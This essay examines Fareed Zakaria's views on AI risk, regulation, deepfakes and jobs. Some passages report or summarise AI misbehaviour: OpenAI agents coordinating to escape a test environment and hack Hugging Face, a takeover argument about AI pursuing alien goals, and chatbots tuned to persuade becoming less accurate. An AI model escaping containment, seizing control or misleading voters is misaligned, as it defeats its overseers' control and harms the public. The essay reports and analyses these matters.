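# Fareed Zakaria on AI risk, regulation and US-China technological rivalry

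## Zakaria's career and his account of technological upheaval

Fareed Zakaria is an Indian-born American journalist and author who writes about international politics. Since 2008 he has hosted *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (Global Public Square), a weekly CNN programme that opens with his commentary, followed by interviews. He also writes a column for the Washington Post, and since 2023 he has often discussed artificial intelligence in both. He approaches AI as a student of politics and history and has no background as a technologist. He mostly asks who gains and who loses from a new technology, how voters and governments react, and how the balance of power between countries changes.

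Zakaria grew up in Mumbai and studied at Yale before taking a Harvard doctorate in government, which *Fareed Zakaria, Age of Revolutions* (Farrell, 2024) dates to 1993. He discussed his dissertation and later career with the economist Tyler Cowen in *Fareed Zakaria on the Age of Revolutions, the Power of Ideas* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024). The dissertation, supervised by the political scientist Samuel Huntington, asked why the United States, the world's leading industrial power by about 1880, took so long to become a military and diplomatic power. He answered that the nation was rich but its state was weak and could not easily tax or raise troops. Huntington offered him an assistant professorship, but at 28 he chose instead to become managing editor of the journal *Foreign Affairs*. He later edited *Newsweek International* before moving into television. He told Cowen that he regards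 his books as his most important work and his column and television programme as relatively trivial, so the books are the place to look for his general theory.

Since 2023, Zakaria has repeatedly used the terms "generative AI" and "frontier model" in his writing. Generative AI means systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that produce text, images, sound or code on request. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.

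### Robots and digital life in 2020

Zakaria wrote *Ten Lessons for a Post-Pandemic World* in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the book discusses an older kind of AI. In the lesson titled "Life Is Digital" he argued that Covid-19 was speeding up the move of work and daily life onto the internet. He connected automation to the danger of infection, since machines could replace people whose working side by side had become a health risk. Open Letters Review's *Ten Lessons for a Post-Pandemic World by Fareed Zakaria* (2020) quotes his forecast that the pandemic's most lasting effect on AI would probably come from "the rise of robots", more than from any medical breakthrough.

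Publishers Weekly's *Ten Lessons for a Post-Pandemic World* praised the forecast about online life and called the material on robots and AI tangential to the virus. That seems fair, but the passage is still useful because it shows that an informed generalist in 2020 expected machines to replace people in shared physical spaces. The AI that reached a mass public two years later was software that wrote prose and code, and its spread did not depend on an epidemic. Joffe (2020), in *Life after the pandemic*, called Zakaria's book "applied history" and cautioned about historical analogies. Both the label and the caution apply more strongly to his next book.

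### The theory of backlash

*Age of Revolutions: Progress and Backlash from 1600 to the Present* appeared in March 2024, after about ten years of work. Its starting point was the Tea Party, the conservative movement that upended the Republican Party after 2009. In *Revolutions and the Rule of Law* (Feinberg, Zakaria and Patja, 2025), a podcast marking a new edition of the book, Zakaria said the movement puzzled him because it broke the usual pattern of twentieth-century politics. Parties had fought over the role of the state in the economy, with blue-collar voters mostly on the left and richer voters on the right. Now working-class voters were taking over the party of the right, and professionals were filling the party of the left. He looked for earlier periods when politics had realigned this way and found them after bursts of economic and technological change.

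His theory depends on an unusual definition of revolution. He told the host Brian Lehrer in WNYC's *Revolutionary Eras, Then and Now* that a revolution is a lasting transformation of society's economic and technological basis that changes how people think of themselves. By that definition, the American Revolution barely qualifies, because it left slavery and the landed elites in place. He places the real transformation of America between 1860 and 1880, when civil war and industry remade the country.

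Zakaria then argues that new technology and new forms of trade change how people earn a living, which in turn changes their identity. In the Industrial Revolution, people who had thought of themselves as peasants began to think of themselves as workers and to demand rights as workers. In richer societies, where most people's material needs are met, identity is based more on sex, race, sexuality or national origin. The new identities unsettle those who were comfortable with the old ones, and a backlash follows. The backlash may have economic roots, but Zakaria holds that it takes a cultural form. People feel that their world has turned upside down and want the earlier one back, which is why he regards "again" as the most important word in "Make America Great Again".

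Zakaria takes from Marx the idea that economic change leads to political change, but rejects Marxist politics. He borrows the phrase "acids of modernity" from the columnist Walter Lippmann, writing in 1929, for the way constant change dissolves each belief or custom before a new one can settle. He also denies that upheaval must end well. He told his Portuguese translator, Bruno Cardoso Reis, in *From an Age of Revolutions to a Revolutionary Election* (2024), that progress and reaction form a kind of Hegelian dialectic, in which both shape the society that emerges. His example is the United States after the abolition of slavery, where the reaction produced a century of Jim Crow, the system of legal segregation in the South.

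### Why the Dutch succeeded and the French failed

The Dutch Republic is Zakaria's model of an upheaval that settled. In the late sixteenth century the northern, Protestant provinces of the Netherlands broke away from the Catholic Habsburg empire. Their economy was already unusual. According to Washington Monthly's *Fareed Zakaria and Our Tumultuous World* (2024), fewer than a quarter of Dutch workers were in agriculture, when most Europeans farmed, and more than half were in trade and manufacturing. The Dutch reclaimed land from the sea and built better ocean-going ships. The Dutch East India Company sold shares to the public, which led to the first stock exchange, and the Bank of Amsterdam performed many of the functions of a central bank.

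Zakaria argues that Dutch wealth came first and led to changes in politics and identity. Trade created a middle class that wanted rights. As the Dutch grew richer and more skilled, they also began to see themselves as a distinct people, Protestants rather than Habsburg subjects. A merchant republic with factions, interest groups and some religious toleration suited a population that already lived by commerce. England adopted much of this model after 1688, when Parliament invited the Dutch leader William of Orange and his wife Mary to the throne. Zakaria's main evidence that something new had begun is that average incomes, nearly flat for centuries, started rising in the Netherlands and then in Britain.

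In France in 1789, political change came before social change. A political elite in Paris overthrew a centralised monarchy and decreed liberty, equality and fraternity for a country that was still rural, with few large trading cities and only a small merchant class. Too few people lived the way the new leaders assumed. The leaders met resistance with force, first against aristocrats and then against anyone who seemed insufficiently committed to the revolution, and Napoleon eventually crowned himself emperor. "Even on its own terms, it was a failure," Zakaria told WNYC. He sees the same error in Iran, where the Shah tried to modernise too far and too fast and provoked a reaction that has lasted more than four decades.

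The order and pace of events therefore both matter in Zakaria's theory. Britain's industrialisation shows that even violent economic change need not destroy a political system. Zakaria calls it "the mother of all revolutions" because it replaced human and animal muscle with inanimate energy and moved whole populations off the land. He argues that Britain got through it partly because its political system gradually extended the vote to male workers, and partly because religion, tradition and community steadied people while their livelihoods changed. Conservative leaders such as Benjamin Disraeli in Britain and Otto von Bismarck in Germany also learned to win over the new working class with patriotism, while the left offered class solidarity.

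### Where AI fits

By this test AI belongs with the Dutch ships and the steam engine, because it spreads through companies and users rather than by government decree. The one substantial remark about AI in the conversation with Cowen makes a similar point: Nvidia designed its chips for video games, and they turned out to be ideal for AI, while Washington was subsidizing Intel, which had already fallen behind. Zakaria expects bottom-up change to last, but he does not expect it to be peaceful.

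Zakaria writes little about AI in *Age of Revolutions*. Its technology chapter, "Information Unbound", covers the whole digital revolution in about thirty pages. In a New York Times review, available as Portside's *Fareed Zakaria’s Speed Date With the Liberal World Order*, the legal scholar Tim Wu complained that the chapter spends a page on the 1830s, jumps to the 1990s, and then moves through social media, ChatGPT and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Zakaria uses ChatGPT largely to show the speed of change. It reached 100 million users in two months, getAbstract's *Constant Turmoil* reports from the book, while Facebook took four years. His broader conclusion is that digital life has brought convenience and efficiency but weakened "civic engagement, intimacy, and authenticity", and AI appears in the book mainly as the newest stage of that process.

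He went further in later interviews. In *Will AI mean the end of liberal democracy?* (2024), Sean Illing, host of the Vox podcast *The Gray Area*, asked him whether the digital revolution might prove the most revolutionary period in human history, and Zakaria said he suspected it would. Industrialisation at first took hold in a handful of countries around the North Atlantic, he said, whereas a poor farmer in India now does business on a smartphone, and each new product spreads faster than the one before. On the television programme *Firing Line*, in PBS's *Fareed Zakaria* (2024), he said he expected AI to do great good on balance, for example by curing disease and perhaps by removing carbon from the atmosphere. But he worried that, although new industries have usually replaced lost jobs in the long run, AI might destroy work so quickly that people would wait a long time for new jobs.

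His most distinctive point about AI and politics also comes from the conversation with Illing. "You can't un-invent AI," he said, and nobody can fully reverse globalisation either. People who feel displaced therefore have few targets within reach, and political institutions are among them. Anger that begins with a technology may end up directed at courts, elections or immigrants. This is why he said liberal democracy itself was at stake in the AI revolution. The argument is plausible but hard to check, because people taking part in a backlash caused by AI might hardly mention it.

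By November 2024 his language had changed. He told Cardoso Reis that the software revolution had rewarded people who manipulate words, code and images, and had stripped bargaining power from people who work with their hands. He said AI would probably take this one or more steps further. That prediction is open to doubt, because generative AI itself produces words, code and images, and might as easily erode the advantage of the people who gained from the software revolution. Zakaria partly recognised this when he asked what it would mean to be human once a computer can "outthink" people who have always prized themselves as thinkers. He then went much further, claiming that AI is the first technology humans do not ultimately control and that it will prove more revolutionary than any of the revolutions in his book.

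That claim is in tension with the book. Four centuries of history offer some guidance about AI if it is one more turn in a cycle that began with Dutch merchants, but much less if it is unlike anything in those centuries, as he suggested to Cardoso Reis. He did not say in that conversation how control would pass from people to machines, and he did not try to reconcile the two positions.

### The case against the theory

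Zakaria sets out to find the "predictable consequences" of revolutionary eras, but historians doubt that this can be done. A critic in The New York Review of Books argues that people cannot even be sure they are living in such an era until its course is known. The critic also calls identity politics, as he uses it, a "baggy term". It covers Dutch Protestants, French patriots, civil rights marchers and anti-immigrant crusades, so in Zakaria's account it drives both the progress and the backlash of his subtitle.

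Zakaria's account is even less precise about timing. He told Cardoso Reis that the industrialisation and immigration of the 1870s to 1890s brought on the backlash of the 1920s and 1930s. He told Feinberg and colleagues that the closer parallel to the present is the conservative nationalism of the late nineteenth century, which arose while that industrialisation was still under way. A theory in which the reaction can arrive at once or forty years later is very hard to refute. It does imply that the reaction should be nostalgic and cultural even when its causes are economic, but it doesn't indicate when the AI boom would provoke one or how much disruption that would take.

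He answers that he never meant the pattern to work like a law. He described himself to Feinberg as more a social scientist than a historian, starting with large structural forces and then adding the accidents of leaders and moments. When Feinberg listed the parallels between Weimar Germany and the present-day United States, Zakaria accepted them and said "These patterns recur", but he expected American democracy to survive. Germany had suffered defeat in a world war, hyperinflation and then the Depression, and he thought the American shocks far milder. This is a sensible reply, but in making it he concedes that the size of the shock decides the outcome, and the size of AI's shock can't be worked out from the pattern alone.

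Another complaint is that Zakaria chose his cases to flatter gradual reform. The New York Review of Books points out that the Dutch fought Spain for eighty years and that rich oligarchs dominated their politics until well into the 1800s. England's settlement of 1688 was fairly bloodless because the English had already fought a civil war and executed a king a generation earlier. Violent revolution may sometimes help make possible the steady reform that Zakaria admires. Wu also objects that the French revolutionaries wanted progress, growth and disruption, which Zakaria treats as marks of liberalism, yet he counts their revolution as illiberal, partly because they imposed it from above. His definition of a liberal revolution therefore partly presupposes success. From a conservative perspective, Juicy Ecumenism's *Reflections on Revolutions* (2024) admired the book's Burkean caution but objected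 that its logic ends up equating liberalism with progress.

Zakaria defends his selection of revolutions by arguing that people dwell on failures. He told Feinberg that the word "revolution" makes people think of the guillotine and the Bolsheviks, while the quieter Dutch and English successes did more to make the modern world. He also admits in the book to painting "with a broad brush" and leaving out many revolutions, but neither point answers the objection about 1688.

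The critique in The New York Review of Books also faults him for leaving slavery and colonialism almost entirely out of the story. Britain imported 80 per cent of its cotton from the American slave states in 1860, and used tariffs to destroy India's textile manufacture. When Lehrer raised colonialism on WNYC, Zakaria said the British preached liberty and refused it to Indians, which he called the central paradox of liberalism. He added that much of the history since has been the slow extension of the same ideas to everyone. His answer dealt with the moral charge but did not address the economic one, that coerced labour helped to pay for the upheavals he presents as home-grown.

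Wu makes the most telling criticism for AI, which is that Zakaria prefers slow, moderate political change but forgives radical economic change even when it brings mass suffering, because Britain's exploited factory workers were still better off than their parents. Wu observes that a warning against moving too fast and displacing too many people describes the global economy of the past forty years, which Zakaria largely defends. Zakaria concedes much of this. He told Lehrer that globalisation made countries richer but moved at an unprecedented speed and scale, and that governments never spent enough of the proceeds on the people who lost. He thinks the Dutch, the Danes and the Swedes managed better by pairing very free markets with generous safety nets. The remedies in his conclusion follow that example: paid parental leave, subsidised childcare, some redistribution of wealth and a programme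 of national service. None of them is specific to AI, and most would take years to legislate and build, which is a problem because Zakaria expects the displacement to come quickly.

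## The dangers and promise of AI, and the rules he wants

Since 2024 Zakaria's hopes for AI have changed less than his fears. In 2024 he hoped it would bring cures for disease and perhaps a way to take carbon out of the air, and two years later he still spoke of AI products with admiration. His fears have shifted from job losses towards losing control of AI, and in September 2026 he published a column asking whether AI might be inhuman.

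Zakaria's tone was lighter in January 2024, when he chaired the World Economic Forum panel *Technology in a Turbulent World*. He told Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, that people had opposite worries about AI, that it would end humankind and that it still couldn't drive their cars. By November he was telling Cardoso Reis that humans do not ultimately control AI.

Two authors he has interviewed on GPS had already published similar arguments. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, argued in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that governments and companies must find a way to contain AI and synthetic biology, though he was not sure they could. The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in *Nexus* (2024) that AI is an agent rather than a tool, because it can make decisions and produce ideas by itself. Zakaria's remark is closer to Harari's argument but leaves out Harari's reason,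 which is that an algorithm can choose what millions of people read, while a printing press cannot choose which books to print.

### Questions about the companies

In October 2025, Zakaria interviewed the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, a critical book about OpenAI. Introducing her on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2025), he wondered whether the AI industry itself was getting out of control, even before its product outsmarted anyone. He pressed her on the energy that data centres need, and she replied that OpenAI and Meta were planning facilities the size of Manhattan, one of which would use as much energy as New York City. Zakaria said it was not clear what difference winning the race would make, and asked whether it was a "testosterone fueled competition" among egotistical men. Hao agreed.

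He also asked how long the companies could go on without showing a return, and Hao predicted that a bubble would burst. Zakaria called hers "a sobering perspective" but did not say whether he agreed. He himself said that the Trump administration was doing little to regulate or restrain the companies, and that AI now drove the American economy. He credited the economist Jason Furman with finding that AI spending made up about 90 per cent of growth in the latest quarter, but Furman's calculation covered the first half of 2025 and counted all investment in information-processing equipment and software, a much broader category than AI.

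In a CNN interview in February 2026, Zakaria told Gideon Lewis-Kraus, a New Yorker writer who had spent months reporting inside Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, that chatbots had improved strikingly in two years and that the paid versions were "really extraordinary". He asked how their designers could fail to understand why they work. Lewis-Kraus explained that nobody writes explicit instructions for them. A model finds patterns in a huge amount of text and generalises from them, and its makers can't always tell what it has learned.

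Zakaria then asked about the "soul" that Anthropic's staff were trying to give Claude. Lewis-Kraus said they meant its character. They start with a base model, which will continue any text, and train it to prefer the continuations an honest and harmless speaker would produce, hoping those virtues will carry over to new cases. He compared this to raising a child. So seven months before his column, Zakaria had heard how one company tries to keep its AI from being inhuman.

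On CNN on 26 April 2026, Zakaria described Anthropic's model Mythos as unusually powerful and invited Sebastian Mallaby, of the Council on Foreign Relations, to discuss it. Anthropic had given the model only to selected organisations because it was good at hacking.

### The column of September 2026

In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) recounts how the alarm of September 2026 began. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hubinger leads work at Anthropic on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its makers intend. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking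 laboratories and governments to cooperate in "pacing" the most advanced AI, with more outside observers. He also wrote that AI could take over the entire internet in six to twelve months.

Samrat X and Sharma (2026) write in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Altman and Elon Musk backed the calls to slow down, perhaps for self-serving reasons. Thompson (2026) reported in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* that dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere were calling for new safety rules within two days of the resignation.

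Zakaria's column appeared in the Czech weekly Respekt as *AI nemusí být zlá. Co když bude nelidská?* ("AI need not be evil. What if it is inhuman?"). The title distinguishes two dangers that films usually treat as one. An evil machine would want to hurt people, while an inhuman one might have no feelings about them. The subheading makes the much bolder claim that our debates about AI safety miss the point.

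Zakaria's charge is wrong if he means debates among alignment researchers, who have worried about indifferent machines for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard example in 2003: an AI told to make paperclips, and capable enough to overcome any obstacle, turns the planet into paperclips without any ill will.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, makes the same case about the systems companies are building now. He and Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to a critical review on Magzter, they define intelligence as predicting the world and steering it, and expect computers to become better than people at both because they are faster, have perfect memory, and can copy and modify themselves. Developers grow these systems through training rather than programming them line by line, so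 nobody can fully specify what they will end up pursuing. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligent system whose goals differ even slightly from human values will pursue those "alien goals" relentlessly and remove people who get in the way, even if it doesn't hate them. In an interview on the political scientist Mounk's podcast, Soares also discussed why AI is harder to control than ordinary software and what happens when machines develop motivations.

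The charge is fairer against the public debate. VentureBeat illustrated Franzen's article, which tells readers not to worry about extinction, with a picture of a robot staring at knives. Many people picture the danger as a machine that turns on its makers, and they may relax when a chatbot is polite and helpful. A columnist who explains that a system can be dangerous without malice is doing something useful, even if the idea is old.

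The harder question is whether an inhuman mind would be dangerous. Soares's argument is weakest where he infers that an AI with goals slightly different from ours would pursue them relentlessly. People with different values mostly live together, and current models learned from human writing, so their values may be close enough to ours for us to live together too. Anthropic's attempt to give Claude a character relies on something like this. Soares would answer that a system can imitate human virtues without having human motives. That is hard to rule out because, as Lewis-Kraus reports, the builders don't understand much of what they have built.

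Thompson recounts a recent, small-scale case of the behaviour that worries Soares, in which OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human involvement) coordinated to break out of their test environment and hack the website Hugging Face. The agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages describing what they were doing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel analysed the incident in August 2026. The result can be troubling even if the messages show no malice. Still, the incident is better evidence for the early steps of Soares's argument than for its last step, the removal of humanity.

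The word "inhuman" can also describe a society, or an institution such as a hospital or tax office, even when everyone in it is human. Zakaria has had this kind of worry for some time. In his 2024 book he complained that digital life had weakened intimacy and authenticity, and he asked Cardoso Reis what being human would mean once computers could outthink us. If the column's title refers to this worry, Soares's reply doesn't address it, because a perfectly obedient AI could still leave people with less reason to deal with one another.

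Safety researchers have also raised a related concern. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people's work and cooperation. As AI takes over those roles, institutions could gradually stop serving human interests, even if no machine seizes power. This is a minority concern in the field, so the complaint that safety debates neglect it has some merit, but "miss the point" overstates it.

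How useful Amodei's proposal to slow AI down would be depends on the danger. It would help if the danger is that AI develops alien goals, because researchers would have longer to find out what training has produced and outsiders would have a chance to check. It would do little to prevent a colder society unless people used the time to decide what they want to keep in human hands, and a pause of a few months is unlikely to be long enough to settle that.

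Franzen worries less about AI killing humanity than about some people using AI "to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Zakaria has reason to take this seriously. In his monologue of 1 February 2026, he called the expansion of state power the greatest threat to the West and described masked federal officers making arrests without judicial warrants. He did not connect this with AI, but a capable, obedient AI system with no evil aims would still be very useful to a government that wants to watch its critics.

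### Deepfakes, persuasion and distrust

When Zakaria discusses the troubles of democracy, he focuses mainly on trust. In an October 2025 monologue he cited a Pew survey of 23 countries in which a median of 58 per cent of adults were dissatisfied with how their democracy worked. He argued that Americans now see courts, universities, the press and even elections as rigged. Borrowing an idea from the writer Michael Lewis, he compared them to sports fans who have decided that the referee is biased and won't change their minds however accurate the calls are. He brought AI into this argument only as automation, one of several shocks that leave workers afraid of losing their place.

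The argument does help explain why deepfakes matter. These are AI-made recordings or images that imitate real people. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received phone calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Officials quickly exposed the fake, but the suspicion it leaves behind is harder to deal with, because a politician caught on a genuine recording can now call it a fake. Labels and fact-checks work only if people trust those who issue them, and Zakaria thinks people no longer do. He even argued that more transparency can feed cynicism, since it makes bias easier to see.

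The evidence is better on a separate problem, chatbots that argue with voters. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments to test how well 19 language models could persuade 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and telling it how to persuade did so by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the message to the individual made little difference. The most persuasive combination moved opinion by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who initially disagreed.

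The models persuaded people mostly by packing their replies with factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. That is bad news for democracy, but it doesn't quite fit Zakaria's claim that citizens now choose sides by identity rather than policy. If identity alone determined their choices, claims about policy should not have persuaded the participants. But they had agreed to sit through a political conversation, which most voters would not do, so the effect in a real campaign is probably much smaller.

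Zakaria is also wary of letting governments police speech. In the same October programme he criticised European laws against hateful and offensive speech, especially in Britain. Police in England and Wales made more than 12,000 arrests in 2023 over "grossly offensive" online messages. He blamed vague laws that give the police too much discretion. A law against AI misinformation could easily be just as vague. One that covered only impersonation, such as the false Biden calls, would be much easier to defend by his standards.

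### The rules he has backed

Zakaria took a position on regulating technology before he said much about AI. In April 2023, when politicians in Washington were calling for a ban on the Chinese-owned video app TikTok, he wrote columns opposing a ban and calling for regulation of addictive design. Unlike a ban on one company because of its ownership, such regulation would also cover American apps that use the same methods to hold users' attention.

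He came closest to applying this to AI at Davos in January 2026, in an interview with Meredith Whittaker that aired on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2026) on 1 February. Whittaker is president of the foundation behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She gave the example of asking an AI agent to organise a birthday party. The agent needs access to the user's calendar, credit card and browser, and it also needs to read and send Signal messages to find out when friends are free. Signal's encryption protects messages as they travel between phones, but it cannot protect them from software that the owner has allowed to read everything on the phone.

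Whittaker wanted the companies to roll back these "reckless deployments". Zakaria asked whether this wasn't "the classic case where you need government regulation". He said the companies would not regulate themselves because they were in a "mad competition" and none wanted to put itself at a disadvantage. Amodei's appeal in September fits this diagnosis, since he asked the laboratories to slow down together.

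That is an argument for having rules, but Zakaria named no law, agency or test in the exchange and did not ask Whittaker what a good rule would require. He also didn't draw on his own case against banning TikTok, which would have given him a start. Regulators could leave agents on the market but limit what they may read, for instance by letting the maker of a messaging app refuse them access.

More specific examples of regulation were available. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, required the largest developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks. Neither law would have done much about an agent reading private messages, which suggests that a call for "regulation" settles little until someone specifies the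 danger it should address.

Another difficulty is who would enforce the rules, as Zakaria's monologue in the same programme as the Whittaker interview shows. He accused the Trump administration of using regulatory power to punish and reward companies, and said that capitalism "starts resembling a patronage system" when routine approvals depend on a firm's politics. One of his examples was the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the left-wing group Media Matters, which a judge had found likely to violate the First Amendment. The commission is also the main federal agency for consumer privacy, so it would be an obvious choice to police AI agents. In the monologue, Zakaria contrasted deal-making with industrial policy that works through "published criteria". That standard would suit AI rules too, but he didn't bring it into the interview.

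Economists also object that early rules can protect the large firms they are meant to restrain. The best evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation, the privacy law the European Union began enforcing in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by about 15 per cent after the law took effect. Concentration among those suppliers rose by about 17 per cent, because websites tended to drop the small ones and keep the big ones. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared and the arrival of new ones fell by half.

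Rules can also delay useful products. Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans in March 2023 but did not offer it in the European Union until July, after the Irish privacy regulator raised questions. A four-month delay is a minor harm if the questions were good ones. The effect on competition is more serious, and it lends some support to Samrat X and Sharma's suspicion that AI company leaders have their own reasons for wanting a slowdown. They add that dismissing the danger for that reason could be catastrophic.

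Legislators can limit the damage to small firms by exempting them, as California did when it imposed its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A rule about extinction or large-scale hacking can exempt small firms because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But exempting them from a privacy rule would leave Whittaker's problem unsolved, because a small company's agent can read private messages just as well as Google's can.

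Mallaby thinks the difficulty goes deeper. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, he argues that American policymakers want to calm an anxious public, sustain innovation and stay ahead of China, and that piecemeal fixes will fail because these aims conflict. Zakaria's remark to Whittaker concerned only competition between companies, which a national law could in principle restrain, but an American law would not bind Chinese developers.

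## Work, education and the value of human skills

Zakaria is calmer about AI's effect on jobs than about who will control it. In 2024 he worried that AI might destroy work faster than the economy could replace it. In his *Bard College Commencement Address* (2026), he told graduates that AI would transform perhaps every profession represented there, but on employment he said only that "some types of jobs might change". His remarks suggest a painful transition rather than lasting mass unemployment, and he has given no number or date for it. He also fears a loss of status and purpose. He said at Bard that workers worry about being measured against algorithms that never tire, and that the real danger is that people will try to become more like machines.

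Others forecast far worse. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. It also quotes the economist Anton Korinek, who predicts that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, would not ultimately reward workers as the Industrial Revolution did. Zakaria's optimism depends on new industries creating new jobs, as they usually have. Korinek's prediction challenges this, because a machine that can learn almost any task could take the new jobs too.

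### What his guests predict

On CNN on 24 May 2026, the day after the Bard speech, Zakaria described a "punishing job market" for new graduates, whose unemployment rate had been around 6 per cent for about a year. The journalist Derek Thompson told him that, for the first time in three decades of records, young graduates were more likely to be unemployed than the general population. The change came around 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. But employment had fallen just as much among young people who had not gone to college, and the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that same year, so Thompson suspected a general slowdown in hiring. Zakaria cautioned that part of the gap might be statistical, because the unemployment rate counts only people who are looking for work, and recent graduates are more likely to be looking.

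Thompson also contrasted the tractor, which wiped out 99 per cent of America's working horses, with the spreadsheet, which made a task so cheap that people found far more of it to do. Zakaria used the spreadsheet example on CNN in June, after saying that panic about AI and jobs might be premature. He said people had expected Excel to replace accountants, but the number of accountants grew. But NPR's *Planet Money* reported in 2015 that while the United States had gained about 600,000 accountants since 1980, it had lost about 400,000 bookkeepers and accounting clerks.

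Zakaria's guest that day, the policy researcher Molly Kinder, expects losses of that kind. She calls the coming period the "messy middle" and thinks it could last decades. In her view, total employment may hold up, but people in some occupations will lose their livelihoods, especially those who could do their job locked in a closet with a computer. She compared this to deindustrialisation, when the American economy grew while manufacturing regions suffered, and expects a similar political backlash. Her forecast fits Zakaria's theory of backlash better than his own Excel example, because it explains how a backlash could begin while unemployment is still low.

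In his November 2025 monologue, Zakaria said the main class divide now separates people who flourish in a "credential driven economy" from those who feel locked out of it. Kinder's messy middle would hurt many people who already have the credentials, so it would also change who is angry.

Asutosh Padhi, a senior partner at the consulting firm McKinsey, told Zakaria on CNN in August that about 88 per cent of American companies had adopted AI, but that it had made a really meaningful difference to only about 6 per cent. He said broad productivity gains took 75 years to arrive with electricity, 50 with computers and 25 with mobile phones and the internet. Zakaria concluded that companies were at the beginning of a long transformation. But the delays Padhi cited shrink by 25 years each time, so they are weak evidence that AI's delay will be long. Padhi saw limited evidence of job losses so far,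 though in software, where adoption is further along, entry-level openings had fallen while total jobs kept growing.

A collapse in AI investment could also eliminate jobs, even if AI replaced no workers. In November 2025 Zakaria asked the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, who wrote a history of the 1929 crash, on CNN whether AI was a bubble, though they didn't discuss employment. Sorkin said that the euphoria resembled that of the 1920s and that some kind of fall had to come, but he would not say when. Zakaria made no forecast, but he noted that Alan Greenspan, as chairman of the Federal Reserve, had warned of "irrational exuberance" four years before the dot-com bubble burst. He also said that the biggest spenders on AI were highly profitable and weren't taking on debt. The claim about debt was already out of date, because Meta had sold $30 billion of bonds at the end of October.

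### Who has lost work so far

The best American evidence comes from Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) they used payroll records covering millions of workers to compare employment, by age, in occupations more and less exposed to AI. They also compared workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of many shocks that hit a whole company, such as higher interest rates. They first estimated a 13 per cent relative decline in employment for the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs. In August 2026, in a new paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

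The 19 per cent figure is a gap between groups, so it does not mean that employers have laid off one young worker in five. Firms may have hired fewer beginners, and some of those not hired may have found other work. The comparison within firms weakens Thompson's explanation, although high interest rates could still hurt a company's junior programmers more than its junior sales staff.

The Banque de France found a similar pattern in October 2026. Permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, but there was no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada, however, found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Young Canadians were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI, as one would expect from Thompson's explanation.

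So Zakaria is right that panic about total employment is premature. But the American and French results suggest that some harm has probably begun for people starting out in exposed occupations, and a slow start can reduce earnings for years. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012) that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9 per cent less at first and took about ten years to catch up.

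### What he wants done

Zakaria still favours the mix of free markets and safety nets that he admires in northern Europe. According to S2G Investments' *Navigating Progress and Backlash with Fareed Zakaria*, a summary of a June 2026 podcast, he also wants company leaders to take on retraining voluntarily. This is hard to reconcile with his remark to Whittaker that competition keeps AI companies from regulating themselves. Competition also discourages retraining, because a rival can hire the worker after another company has paid for the training.

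Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, followed Padhi on GPS in August with more specific proposals. Her father lost his job at a Rhode Island watch factory at 56, when the work went to China. She had raised $600 million, much of it from companies, for a project called Raise Us, according to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. It works with governors of both parties to test new kinds of help, including wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone loses a job and takes a lower-paid one. Zakaria asked how she would win over Republican states but did not endorse a particular measure.

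There is good evidence for wage insurance. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied a federal programme for people who had lost jobs to trade, which offered wage insurance only to those aged 50 or over. Workers who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run. But wage insurance does not help graduates with no previous wage to insure, who show the clearest signs of harm. Raimondo's other idea, a year of service for entry-level workers, would reach them, and it resembles the national service Zakaria proposed in *Age of Revolutions*.

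### The case for a liberal education

*In Defense of a Liberal Education* (2015) sets out Zakaria's view of what young people should learn. A liberal education covers the humanities, arts and sciences without training students for a particular job. Zakaria (2015) complained that politicians, businesspeople and many educators now preferred skills-based learning, and that parents feared a liberal education would cost them their life savings.

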